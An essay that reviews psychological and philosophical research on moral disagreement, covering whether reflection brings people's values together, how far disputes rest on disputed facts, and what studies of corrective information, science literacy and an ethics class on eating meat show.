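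The historical reason is weaker than it looks, because trade, wealth and political pressure could have produced the same trend, and the trend itself is in doubt. Forethought cites a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over forty years on issues such as divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality. Acceptance rose in the West and stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. Forethought had not checked the study and warns that the result may depend on which values the researchers measured.

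The same participant had a better answer to examples like Alexander's. A Catholic's ideal world looks nothing like a hedonistic utilitarian's, but the participant thought Catholicism was false and expected Catholics who reflected well to give it up. The two people might therefore eventually agree, even though their present doctrines never could. Catholics will not accept the example, but the distinction between people and their doctrines is sound. People can abandon a theory when they see where it leads, and a prediction of what they would want after reflection has to allow for that.

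Alexander feels drawn to several moral systems at once, and is repelled by any one of them when someone carries it to an extreme and ignores the rest. Someone like that might stop where the systems begin to diverge, and choose a world that resembles the best of the present. Several of his readers recommended this. If most people are like Alexander, their agreement could last much longer than a comparison of pure theories suggests.

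The participant's opponent in the online discussion thought that reflection has many attractors, meaning points towards which a person's values tend to move. These attractors need not bring people together. If Grace's values move towards one point and Hugh's towards another 40 units away, each will reach a settled opinion, but they will stay about 40 units apart. So even if people's views become stable when they reflect, that is not evidence that people converge.

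Forethought doubts that human similarity is enough to make people's moral views converge. There are so many possible experiences that two people would be extremely unlikely to agree on the best one merely because both are human. Convergence would require something in the world that led even very different beings to the same view. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be far better than those for any other, or having a good experience might itself incline someone to believe that it was good.

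This argument is persuasive about the task Forethought sets, where a near miss may lose most of the value, but much less so about executions or slavery, where people can agree without having exactly the same values. People could be similar enough to reach a lasting consensus against slavery and still be unable to agree on how to use a galaxy.

Future people may also be less alike, though there is little evidence about this. Forethought expects that some will enhance themselves or move their minds onto computers and then alter them, which would allow much larger and more varied changes. In another online discussion, a participant who said they had barely thought about it expected uploaded and genetically engineered humans to keep values closely correlated with ours.

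People may not want to follow their values to the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for her partner. She may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection she would no longer give her partner's interests special weight, and would spend the money on strangers instead. She buys the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people would likewise ignore the advice of their reflective selves. If so, some illusory agreements will last because nobody follows the underlying values far enough to discover that they differ.

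### Telling drift from pull

The second model suggests where to look for evidence. The table gives the typical distance between two people who start either in the same place or 50 units apart, with and without a pull towards a common point.

| | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Start together, no pull** | 4.5 | 45 |
| **Start together, pull** | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| **Start 50 apart, no pull** | 50 | 67 |
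| **Start 50 apart, pull** | 18 | 3.2 |

People who start with similar views and reflect only a little will still be close afterwards, whether reflection pulls views together or lets them drift apart. Forethought is therefore right that present agreement among people with similar backgrounds is weak evidence about what would happen later. But it is equally weak evidence for drift. People who start far apart are much more informative, because a pull of this size would bring them noticeably closer after only a few steps.

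A good study would therefore recruit people with sharply opposed moral views, such as Nadia and Omar on foreign aid, and give them the same facts first, so that nobody mistook a factual correction for a change in values. They would then reflect for a long time in separate groups that did not know each other's conclusions. Otherwise they might converge through conformity, as Sherif's subjects did in the dark room. If each group agreed internally but the groups settled on different views, conformity or several attractors would explain the result better than a single attractor. Researchers could also check whether particular arguments persuade people in one direction and hardly ever in the other, since pure drift should move about as many people each way.

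Moral philosophers still disagree, which counts somewhat against a strong pull toward agreement. But they are a poor sample, since they chose the profession, read many of the same books and can make a career by defending an unusual position. And if separate groups did converge, we could not tell whether good arguments or human nature had caused this, because all the participants would be human.

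## How much moral disagreement rests on disputed facts

Anthropologists, historians and psychologists have documented many moral differences, but philosophers who write about radical disagreement seldom cite them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this partly understandable, because the researchers were usually not asking whether the differences would persist under ideal conditions. A researcher can show that two peoples judge an act differently without checking whether they hold the same factual beliefs about it.

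To trace a dispute to facts or to values, a study has to show whether the two sides would still reach different moral verdicts if they held the same factual beliefs. Few studies show this, though some come much closer than others.

### Beliefs about the act

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel has long argued that people differ less in their basic moral concerns than their disagreements suggest. In *The Culture of Morality* (2002), he says that almost everyone is committed to welfare, rights and justice "in one way or another", and that people everywhere weigh these against personal goals and practical needs. If he is right, many disputes must come from something else, such as different beliefs about what an act is or what effects it has.

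In *Judging social issues*, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) looked for differing factual beliefs behind American disputes about abortion, homosexuality and pornography. They questioned high-school and university students about these issues and, for comparison, about killing and rape. The students agreed that killing and rape would be wrong whatever the law said. They disagreed about the other three issues, and those who disapproved of a practice were often reluctant to ban it. Their judgments on these three issues tended to follow their assumptions about whether a fetus is a human life, whether homosexuality is natural, and whether pornography harms anyone.

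Only some of these assumptions are like the number Ann and Ben disagree about. Researchers could in principle find out whether pornography makes men more violent. But two people can agree on all of embryology and still disagree about whether a fetus is "a life", because that phrase often means a being it would be wrong to kill. "Unnatural" has the same problem. So a researcher can't give both sides the same belief about the fetus without settling part of the moral question.

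In her 1991 experiments, Cecilia Wainryb varied the factual assumptions behind people's moral judgments. One case involved a father who spanks his child for misbehaving. People's view of him depended on whether they thought spanking was a good way to teach children, and when Wainryb asked them to assume the opposite of what they believed, many changed their verdict. This is evidence that factual beliefs help to produce moral verdicts rather than merely accompany them.

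Wainryb showed that moral verdicts change when the facts do, but that is only half of what the test requires. It doesn't show whether people who began on opposite sides would end up agreeing. Two parents might both approve of spanking if it worked well enough and still disagree about how well it has to work, like Ann and Dora with executions.

### Who can be harmed

Kurt Gray's research group has made the most ambitious recent attempt to trace political disputes to something like a factual belief. The group thinks that people judge an act immoral when they see someone intentionally harming someone else. If everybody judges this way, liberals and conservatives must disagree because they see different victims. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies of "assumptions of vulnerability", or beliefs about who is especially open to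 harm and mistreatment.

In the first main study described by Dolan (2026) in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, 400 people read six scenarios, including students burning an American flag and officials detaining illegal immigrants at the border. They rated how immoral each was on a scale from one to five, and how vulnerable its target was. The vulnerability ratings predicted the moral ratings better than political orientation did.

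Later studies grouped the possible victims into the environment, marginalised groups, the powerful (such as police officers) and the divine. Among 932 participants, liberals rated the environment and marginalised groups as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. The same pattern appeared among 1,832 religious Americans. It also appeared among 403 people who read only abstract definitions of the four groups, so it was not just a reaction to charged words such as "immigrants". When 920 people answered twice, a week apart, their ratings hardly changed. And when 186 people chose between pairs of real charities, to which the researchers donated money, they tended to choose those that helped the groups they had rated as vulnerable.

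The two sides also agree more than these differences suggest. People on the far left and the far right both rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. People on the far left saw a much larger gap between the groups than people on the far right did, and they saw executives as almost impossible to harm.

In a University at Buffalo School of Management press release, *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026), Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, recommended that people who want to reduce political conflict address perceptions of vulnerability rather than underlying values, because the values "aren't that different to begin with".

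The studies don't establish this, mainly because a vulnerability rating is not a purely factual belief. Participants rated how open a target was to harm, victimisation and mistreatment, and the last two words are partly moral. A flag can't suffer, so someone who calls it vulnerable to mistreatment may just be saying that burning it is wrong. In that case, the rating predicts the moral verdict because it restates it. The early studies also suggest that the ratings are partly moral, since people who rated something as more vulnerable also gave it higher moral status. Asking how often people assault police officers, or how many immigrants fall ill in detention, would have been more informative because those answers can be checked.

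Belief in a vulnerable God poses a different problem. It is a belief about how the world is, so a dispute that rests on it would count as factual, but nobody knows how to correct whichever side is wrong.

Womick and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. Some then wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable, some about how the homeless person might be, and the rest only read the story. Those who wrote about the executive judged his refusal less harshly, and those who wrote about the homeless person judged it more harshly. A change in how people see the parties can therefore change their verdict. But the participants learned no new facts about either man, so the exercise worked more like the sympathetic man's description of poverty in Stevenson's example.

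All the samples were American and mostly white, so the four groups of victims may not explain disputes elsewhere.

### Putting a number on the factual share

None of these studies gives the fraction of a moral disagreement that rests on disputed facts, but an invented example shows how researchers could calculate it. Suppose that, on average, liberals rate the immorality of detaining immigrants at 4.0 and conservatives rate it at 2.5. Liberals rate the immigrants' vulnerability at 4.5, and conservatives rate it at 2.5. Within each group, people who rate vulnerability one point higher rate immorality half a point higher.

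Liberals and conservatives differ by 2 points in how vulnerable they rate the immigrants, which corresponds to a difference of 2 × 0.5 = 1 point in their immorality ratings. The total gap in immorality ratings is 1.5 points, so different beliefs about vulnerability account for two-thirds of it. The remaining half a point would persist even if both groups rated the immigrants as equally vulnerable.

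This calculation assumes that beliefs about vulnerability cause the verdicts. If half of the relationship instead exists because people who already condemn the detentions come to see the immigrants as more vulnerable, then giving everyone the same belief would close only half a point of the gap, or a third of it. If all of the relationship exists for that reason, it would close none of the gap. A survey would produce the same results in all three cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the factual share is 67%, 33% or zero.

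The share would also vary by issue. Dolan reports a study in which 484 people gave their positions on eight political controversies. Their assumptions about vulnerability predicted their positions on the environment and marginalised groups much better than a standard measure of moral values did, but the advantage was smaller on some other issues. An average across issues would mostly reflect which ones the researchers chose.

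### When the verdict comes first

In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested whether moral views also influence factual beliefs. For one topic, capital punishment, they gave people an essay arguing that executions are either right or wrong in themselves. Neither version mentioned costs or benefits, yet reading one changed people's beliefs about the costs and benefits of executions in the direction that supported its argument.

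In surveys about forceful interrogation, condom education, stem cell research and the death penalty, Liu and Ditto found that the more strongly people thought a practice was wrong whatever its consequences, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This link was stronger among people with strong moral convictions and among people who thought they knew a lot about the subject.

If Carl is like Liu and Ditto's participants, his belief in desert will probably lead him to believe that executions also deter crime, because it is uncomfortable to support a policy that does no good. A researcher who surveys Ann and Carl will then find that both support executions and both believe they deter crime. The researcher might reasonably conclude that this belief explains both verdicts, though only Ann's depends on it. The polls about a strike on Iran are open to the same doubt, since some people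 may have believed that Iran was building a bomb because they already favoured attacking it.

People don't always think it is a mistake to let moral considerations influence factual beliefs. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, studied what people think someone should believe when the evidence conflicts with a moral obligation. For example, the evidence might suggest that a friend committed a crime, while loyalty requires believing him innocent. Participants often thought the moral consideration was a legitimate reason to believe something the evidence did not support. A dispute over the friend's guilt would look factual but would partly be about what friends owe each other.

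Liu and Ditto did not show that most factual beliefs about moral issues arise in this way. Their essays changed beliefs in a single sitting, whereas most people form their opinion of the death penalty over years. Wainryb's participants changed their verdicts when the facts changed, so the influence runs in both directions. Measuring how much runs in each direction requires changing people's factual beliefs and seeing what happens to their verdicts, because a correlation can't show this, however large the sample.

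### Different weights on the same concerns

Moral foundations theory, which the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues, is the best-known account of values as the source of political disagreement. *Spanning our differences*, an article about moral disputes among doctors, lists the five foundations as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to Haidt, people who disagree often weigh these concerns differently. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* summarises findings that liberals in the United States give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

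If the foundations are terminal values, many political disputes are like Nadia and Omar's and could survive full information. But the usual questionnaire doesn't establish that people value the foundations for their own sake. Respondents rate, for instance, how much they agree that all children need to learn respect for authority. One parent may agree because she values obedience in itself, and another because he thinks disrespectful children end up in prison. Both get the same score, but only the second would change his answer if he learned that this was false. Because the questionnaire doesn't hold factual beliefs constant, its scores can't show that a disagreement would survive full information.

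The moral differences between liberals and conservatives are also smaller than most people suppose. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, some participants answered the questionnaire as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. They were right about which side cared more about each moral foundation, but they exaggerated the gaps. For harm and fairness, the liberals and conservatives they imagined differed by more than one standard deviation, which was more than actual liberals and conservatives did.

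Some of the real difference between liberals and conservatives depends on whom they have in mind, as Frimer and colleagues found when they asked about obeying authorities. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends on the Target Group* reports two studies that specified the group. When the group was politically moderate, conservatives still endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than liberals did. When the group was conservative, conservatives expressed more concern about harm than liberals did, reversing the usual result. So the two sides do seem to value somewhat different things, but it is wrong to say that liberals simply care more about harm.

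*Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* contrasts Haidt's explanation with a rival one from John Jost and other psychologists, who hold that people embrace conservatism partly because it reduces fear, anxiety and uncertainty. Haidt and his colleague Jesse Graham replied that this treats conservative principles as symptoms and shows contempt for the people who hold them. If Jost is right, some of the weight conservatives put on loyalty might disappear under ideal conditions that exclude fear. But if frightened people value loyalty more, fear hasn't necessarily distorted their judgement, since people can also learn from danger what loyalty is worth.

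Experiments with moral dilemmas control the facts better, because everyone reads the same story and is told what will happen. Researchers can vary how much good comes from breaking a rule, then measure how much each person's verdict changes. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes three such studies, two with American participants and one with British. Liberals responded more strongly than conservatives to changes in the consequences, but the two groups were equally sensitive to moral rules.

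These studies come close to showing that people hold different values, but participants may not believe the story they are given. Liu and Ditto also used an artificial dilemma, and participants who thought the proposed sacrifice was wrong in itself tended to doubt that it would work. Two people can therefore read the same dilemma but expect different results from the act they are judging.

### The Hopi and the culture of honour

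Brandt spent time among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s, looking for moral differences that no factual belief could explain. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954) he thought he had found some. In his most famous example, Hopi children caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them roughly, often breaking their legs or pulling off their wings, and the birds usually died. Hopi adults saw little wrong with this, but most white Americans would have thought it wrong.

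Brandt asked whether the Hopi had different beliefs about birds, for example that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found no such belief, and concluded that the two groups agreed on the facts but judged the same act differently.

Brandt applied the right test more directly than most of his successors, but he inferred that the beliefs were the same because he had not found a difference. Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), argued that an outsider can hardly ever be sure of this. What an act means to the people who do it depends on many of their other beliefs, and an anthropologist may not know which ones to ask about. She also doubted that a whole culture has a single moral view that a few informants can report. Her first objection is reasonable, but it could be used to explain away any disagreement, since there is always another belief that nobody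 has asked about. The objection weakens Brandt's evidence but does not make it worthless.

White men in the American South killed each other in quarrels more often than white men in the North. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's *Culture of Honor* (1996) traces the difference to a culture of honour brought by settlers from herding regions such as parts of Scotland. Thieves can drive off a herd in a night, so it helped a herdsman to be known for answering every slight with violence.

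In one experiment, an accomplice of the researchers bumped into some white male students at the University of Michigan and insulted them. The researchers measured hormones in the students' saliva before and after. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners, compared with 42% in southerners and 39% in northerners who weren't insulted. Testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners and 6% in insulted northerners.

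Cohen and Nisbett also sent employers around the country a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and had challenged him to come outside. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones. They were no more sympathetic than northern employers to an applicant who had stolen cars, so they were not just more forgiving of criminals.

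John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that the disagreement between North and South about insults would probably persist under ideal conditions, because Southerners did not seem to be ignorant of any relevant fact or to suffer from an obvious distortion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they made this argument tentatively, and a realist could still object that neither side had reflected systematically on its view.

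A simpler objection is that nobody held the facts constant. A southern employer might believe that a man who walks away from a public insult will suffer worse ones later. If this was true where he grew up and false in Michigan, he and a northerner could share a rule about when violence is justified and apply it to different circumstances, like the two societies that disagree about polygamy. The hormone levels also aren't moral judgments, though the employers' letters come closer to expressing them. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) likewise doubted that research on honour could settle the philosophical question, and suggested a study from southern Mexico as a better candidate.

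### Omissions and intentions

Linda Abarbanell and Hauser carried out that study among the Maya, in the Tseltal language, and published it in 2010. They presented dilemmas in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. People in Western samples usually judge it worse to cause a harm than to let the same harm happen, but the rural Mayan participants did not. Like people in Western samples, though, they thought it worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect.

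Abarbanell and Hauser then looked for factual explanations. They checked whether the participants understood the dilemmas, whether they could use the rating scale, and whether they thought a person who acts causes the harm more than one who lets it happen. The participants did think the person who acts causes it more, but they still judged the two equally bad. This study comes closer than any other here to showing that people agree about the facts and differ about what matters morally.

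But Abarbanell and Hauser also questioned a second group of Maya, who were better educated and lived less remotely, and this group judged harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions. Something in schooling or town life may therefore change people's judgments. It could be an argument or a habit of reflection, in which case the rural participants might adopt the distinction under ideal conditions. Or it could be contact with outsiders who already drew the distinction, in which case the second group would have picked up a custom without correcting an error.

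Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared the moral judgments of 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small groups of foragers, herders or farmers. They told participants stories about theft, violence, poisoning a water supply and eating a forbidden food, and varied whether the person in the story had acted on purpose. People in every society took intentions into account, but to very different degrees. In Los Angeles, people judged deliberate wrongs far more severely than accidents, while on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, intent made little difference.

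The stories stated whether the act was deliberate, so everyone was given the same facts. But the Yasawans have a norm against guessing what other people are thinking, and they usually consider an accident that does harm worse than a failed attempt to do it. When Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) asked some of them to think about people's thoughts before judging similar stories, those participants judged the failed attempts more harshly.

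The Yasawans had learned no new fact, and a short exercise seems unlikely to have given them new terminal values. They had only attended to other people's intentions, which they normally don't do. Whether their disagreement with people in Los Angeles is radical then depends on whether a Yasawan under ideal conditions would think about others' intentions more, or would still believe that one shouldn't.

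## What happens to moral views when people learn, argue and reflect

The Yasawans' verdicts changed after a short exercise in thinking about other people's thoughts. Researchers elsewhere have tried to change moral and political views with arguments and correct information. In such studies, the average view may change without people coming any closer to agreement.

Suppose five students rate how wrong it is to eat meat on a seven-point scale, and their ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. After a class, each student's rating is one point higher. The class persuaded all of them, but any two of them disagree as much as before. If they had all finished at 4, the average would have risen by the same amount and the disagreement would have disappeared. Most researchers focus on the average because they want to know whether their information or argument had an effect. Finding out whether disagreement shrinks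 also requires looking at the spread of the ratings.

### Correcting a number

Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. The political scientist John Sides, writing on the website Good Authority, says that people in one survey put the share at 28% on average, when it was 12%. People with more accurate estimates tend to have more favourable views of immigration. If overestimating the share causes hostility, learning the correct figure should reduce it.

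*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run over eleven years, on whether correcting people's beliefs about the size of the immigrant population changes their attitudes to immigration. The researchers told randomly chosen participants the true figure and compared their attitudes with everyone else's. Attitudes hardly changed, even though people's estimates did. In one experiment, estimates fell by six points among people who only read the figure, and by eleven among people who were also told that their own guess was wrong.

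Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes four of the experiments in detail. People said how many legal immigrants the country should admit, on a scale from 1 (increase the number a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, those who received the correct figure averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correct figure seemed to make people slightly less welcoming. In 2008 the result went the other way, with an average of 3.53 for the informed group and 3.83 for the guessers. Two experiments in 2010, with 1,863 people in total, suggested that neither result was reliable. Together, they found that information raised support for restriction by 0.10 points (standard error 0.07), with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.24. By comparison, strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed by 0.58 points in one of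 the 2010 experiments.

The correction had about as little effect on people who had guessed above 35% as on people who had guessed correctly, even though those who had guessed highest had the most to learn and should have been affected most. Telling people the share of immigrants in their own postal district also had no detectable effect.

Hopkins and his colleagues suggest that exaggerated estimates of the number of immigrants may result from hostility to immigrants rather than cause it. This fits Liu and Ditto's finding that moral views influence factual beliefs.

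Alternatively, the number of immigrants may never have mattered much to people's views. A man who opposes immigration because he thinks immigrants commit crimes has little reason to change his mind when he learns that there are fewer immigrants than he thought. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020) describes an experiment that corrected five statistics at once, including immigrants' rates of unemployment and imprisonment. People who saw the correct figures became more supportive of legal immigrants. For example, they were less likely to say that immigrants had brought the United States more disadvantages than advantages over the previous ten years. Sides likewise concludes that who the immigrants are matters more than how many there are.

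Not every fact of this sort has much effect, though. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and attitudes again changed little. The subtitle mentions "shifting goalposts", in which a person who loses one reason for a view puts forward another. *Immigration is difficult* suggests avoiding facts that people already have firm opinions about. Few Americans know how hard it is to immigrate legally, and explaining this seems more likely to change their policy preferences than disputing the effects or scale of immigration.

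These experiments show that a factual error that accompanies a moral or political view may have little to do with causing it. They do not establish that Americans have radically different values about immigration. Someone who still opposes immigration after one correction may do so because of a second false belief, and may not know which belief that is.

Even the successful experiment with five statistics does not show how much disagreement it removed. If supporters of immigration warmed to immigrants as much as opponents did, the two groups would be as far apart as before. The researchers say their information also affected groups opposed to immigration, such as Republicans, but the gap would narrow only if those groups moved further than everyone else.

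### Why better-informed people can be further apart

People with more scientific knowledge sometimes disagree more than people with less. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested their knowledge of basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. To test their skill with numbers, they used questions such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.

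The researchers divided people by social outlook. "Hierarchical individualists" accept a ranked society and dislike collective interference with individuals, while "egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective responsibility. On average, the first group rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 and the second at 7.4.

The two groups were furthest apart among people who knew the most science, where they should have been closest if ignorance caused this division. Among egalitarian communitarians, people with higher test scores were slightly more concerned about the climate (a correlation of 0.08), and among hierarchical individualists, slightly less concerned (−0.12). The researchers found a similar pattern for nuclear power.

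These relationships are weak. Test scores account for less than 1% of the variation in concern within one group and about 1.4% within the other. If ratings within each group are about as spread out as in the whole sample, the gap between the groups is roughly 1.4 points wider among people who score one standard deviation above average than among people who score one standard deviation below. Most of the 4.25-point difference is unrelated to scientific knowledge.

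Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used a large national survey to examine whether political or religious divisions on six issues were wider among more educated people. They found wider divisions on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. They did not find them on nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which are controversial but have not become part of the broader conflict between liberals and conservatives.

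*Polarization for Controversial Scientific Issues Increases With More Education*, a university news article (Rea, 2017), reported that people's beliefs "become increasingly polarized with education". This wording suggests that education pushes people apart, but Drummond and Fischhoff compared people who had different amounts of education and did not test the effect of educating anyone.

If people who care a lot about politics tend to stay in education longer and to follow their party's line, more educated people would be more divided even if no course had ever changed anyone's mind. A person with no interest in politics could then study physics for years without becoming more partisan.

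Kahan and his colleagues do think knowledge plays a part. They point out that one person's beliefs about the climate have almost no effect on the climate, but may have a large effect on that person's friendships. Colleagues might avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about global warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. On this account, people with more knowledge are better at finding reasons to believe what their group believes. The researchers offered this explanation provisionally and asked for experiments to test it.

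Later experiments have given Kahan's view less support than one might expect. In a common test, people decide whether a small table of numbers shows, say, that a policy succeeded. If Kahan is right, people who are good with numbers should use their skill mainly when it helps their side. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested this on five contentious issues with a nationally representative sample in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). People read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, but those who were better with numbers were more accurate whichever side the result favoured.

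Many of the earlier experiments are also hard to interpret because a person's political identity usually goes along with what that person already believes about the facts, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. A conservative who has read for years that gun laws don't reduce crime has some reason to doubt a new study that finds they do, even if he doesn't care what his party thinks. A liberal who has read the opposite has a reason to trust the study. Both could be reasoning well from different information, in which case sharing all of it might lead them to agree.

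General scientific knowledge may also be the wrong kind to measure. Drummond and Fischhoff had a separate measure of what people knew about climate change and nanotechnology specifically, and people who knew more about either topic were not more politically divided over it. But the climate analysis included only 141 people, so it could easily have missed a difference.

*Contested science* tested how people's beliefs change when they see evidence. It found that 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their existing belief about climate change, and 8.8% in their belief about nanotechnology. The others became more moderate, did not change, switched sides or formed an opinion for the first time. Evidence can therefore drive some people further apart, but most participants did not react this way.

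Of these questions, only whether the government should fund stem cell research is a moral one, since it depends partly on what people think of embryos. The studies matter for moral disagreement mainly because a good education evidently doesn't guarantee that people agree on the facts.

### A class on eating meat

An argument may be a better test than a fact, since it can address people's values directly. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students on introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The rest read an essay by Peter Singer, one of the researchers, arguing that people should give money to effective charities instead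 of spending it on luxuries. Each group then discussed its essay with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes.

About a week later, the students answered an anonymous questionnaire. Of those who had studied the ethics of meat, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

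Singer and Cokelet had expected students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change. In earlier research, he had found that philosophy professors condemned eating meat more than other professors did but reported eating it about as often.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2023) reports a repeat of the study with 730 students, all of whom were assigned Rachels's essay. Of these, 518 answered the questionnaire both before and after the class, and agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The table gives the results of both studies. The last column, calculated from the percentages, is the chance that of two students picked at random, one agrees with that statement and the other does not.

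| | Average view (−3 to +3) | Standard deviation | Agree | Chance that two students differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First study, charity class** | −0.46 | 1.69 | 29% | 41% |
| **First study, meat class** | +0.12 | 1.65 | 43% | 49% |
| **Second study, before class** | −0.15 | 1.66 | 37% | 47% |
| **Second study, after class** | +0.48 | 1.61 | 54% | 50% |

The students' average answer moved by about 0.6 points in each study, which is a large change for one essay and one discussion. The spread of their answers, measured by the standard deviation, fell by only 2% or 3%, and two students picked at random were more likely to be on different sides after the class than before.

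That last result is less strange than it looks, because an argument for a minority view increases disagreement as it persuades more people, until about half of them accept it. If agreement eventually reached 90%, the chance that two randomly chosen students disagreed would fall to 18%. A single class can't show whether students are moving towards agreement or an even split.

Individual students also moved by very different amounts. The published figures for the 518 students who answered both questionnaires imply that the changes had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and that students' first and second answers had a correlation of about 0.59. Two students who began four points apart would therefore have finished about 2.3 points apart on average.

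The overall spread hardly changed despite this apparent strong pull towards agreement, so other students who began close together must have moved apart. Much of this could happen without any argument, because people don't always answer a seven-point question the same way twice, and someone who gives an extreme answer once will often give a milder one the next time. A researcher who recruited people with sharply opposed views and asked them to reflect would need a comparison group that answered the same questions twice without reflecting. Otherwise the two sides would seem to converge even if reflection did nothing.

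#### What persuaded the students

Rachels's reasoning may not be what changed their minds. In the first study the students could also watch a film with footage from factory farms, and vegetarians led all the discussions about meat. Agreement afterwards ranged from 27% to 59% depending on which teaching assistant a student had, although everyone had read the same essay.

In the second study, half of the classes watched the film. Afterwards, 51% of students in those classes and 56% in the others agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, a difference small enough to be chance. So seeing the animals suffer seems to have added little to reading and talking about them. This is some evidence against the idea that people mostly need a more vivid picture of what they already know. However, the study could have missed a small effect, and Rachels's essay may have been vivid enough already.

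In the second study, students whose teaching assistant openly ate meat condemned eating meat less than students whose teaching assistant was openly vegetarian. But they too became more critical of it after the class, so they were evidently not just copying their teacher. Students may sometimes have copied each other. At the end of each class, they could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% between classes. One teaching assistant said that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

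The researchers chose the topic partly because they expected the arguments to push students in one direction. Most philosophers who write about factory farming think North Americans should eat less meat from it, and disagree mainly about whether this is a duty or merely a good thing to do. None of the assigned reading defended eating meat, although the teaching assistants raised arguments on both sides. The researchers thought that reflection on a more contentious issue might move students in different directions. A class on capital punishment would therefore be a much harder test of whether argument brings people's views closer together.

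Even a one-sided reading doesn't always persuade. Students who read Singer's essay were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have reacted against the challenge. Or they may have realised how much Singer was asking them to give up, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. Either way, the result fits Enoch's point that people resist moral views that would require large sacrifices.

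The change of opinion about meat may not have lasted, as the researchers asked about it within about a week of the class. They describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues (2020), in which economics students learned about the effects of meat on health and the climate. The share of the students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. Jalil and colleagues measured purchases, not moral views, so the students could have kept any new opinion about meat even after returning to their old eating habits.

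### Philosophers after years of argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some writers give special weight to disagreements among moral philosophers, because philosophers are trained, know each other's arguments and have spent a long time on the questions. If anyone is close to ideal conditions, it is presumably them.

Moral realists usually blame public disagreement on ignorance, self-interest and lack of imagination, so they should expect philosophers to agree more than other people do. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, defends realism but admits that philosophers don't seem to agree more. Excellent philosophers take almost every side of almost every moral controversy, including abortion, eating meat, capital punishment and whether it is worse to kill someone than to let them die. He says they seem no closer to agreement than in Socrates's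 day, and that disagreement seems to have grown.

It is hard to compare the amount of moral disagreement among philosophers today with that in Socrates's day. There are many more philosophers now and they have asked many more questions, so they have more to disagree about. They may have dropped some old views completely while dividing over new problems. Sampson also notes that there is very little disagreement about some questions, such as whether a person's skin colour alone is a reason to harm them.

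The American philosopher Brian Leiter thinks disagreement among philosophers is evidence against objective reasons for action, meaning reasons people have regardless of what they want. Philosophers have argued for generations about what these reasons are, and utilitarians and Kantians still give incompatible answers. If these reasons existed, one might expect so much careful study to have led to more progress. Leiter concludes that the best explanation of the disagreement is that no such reasons exist.

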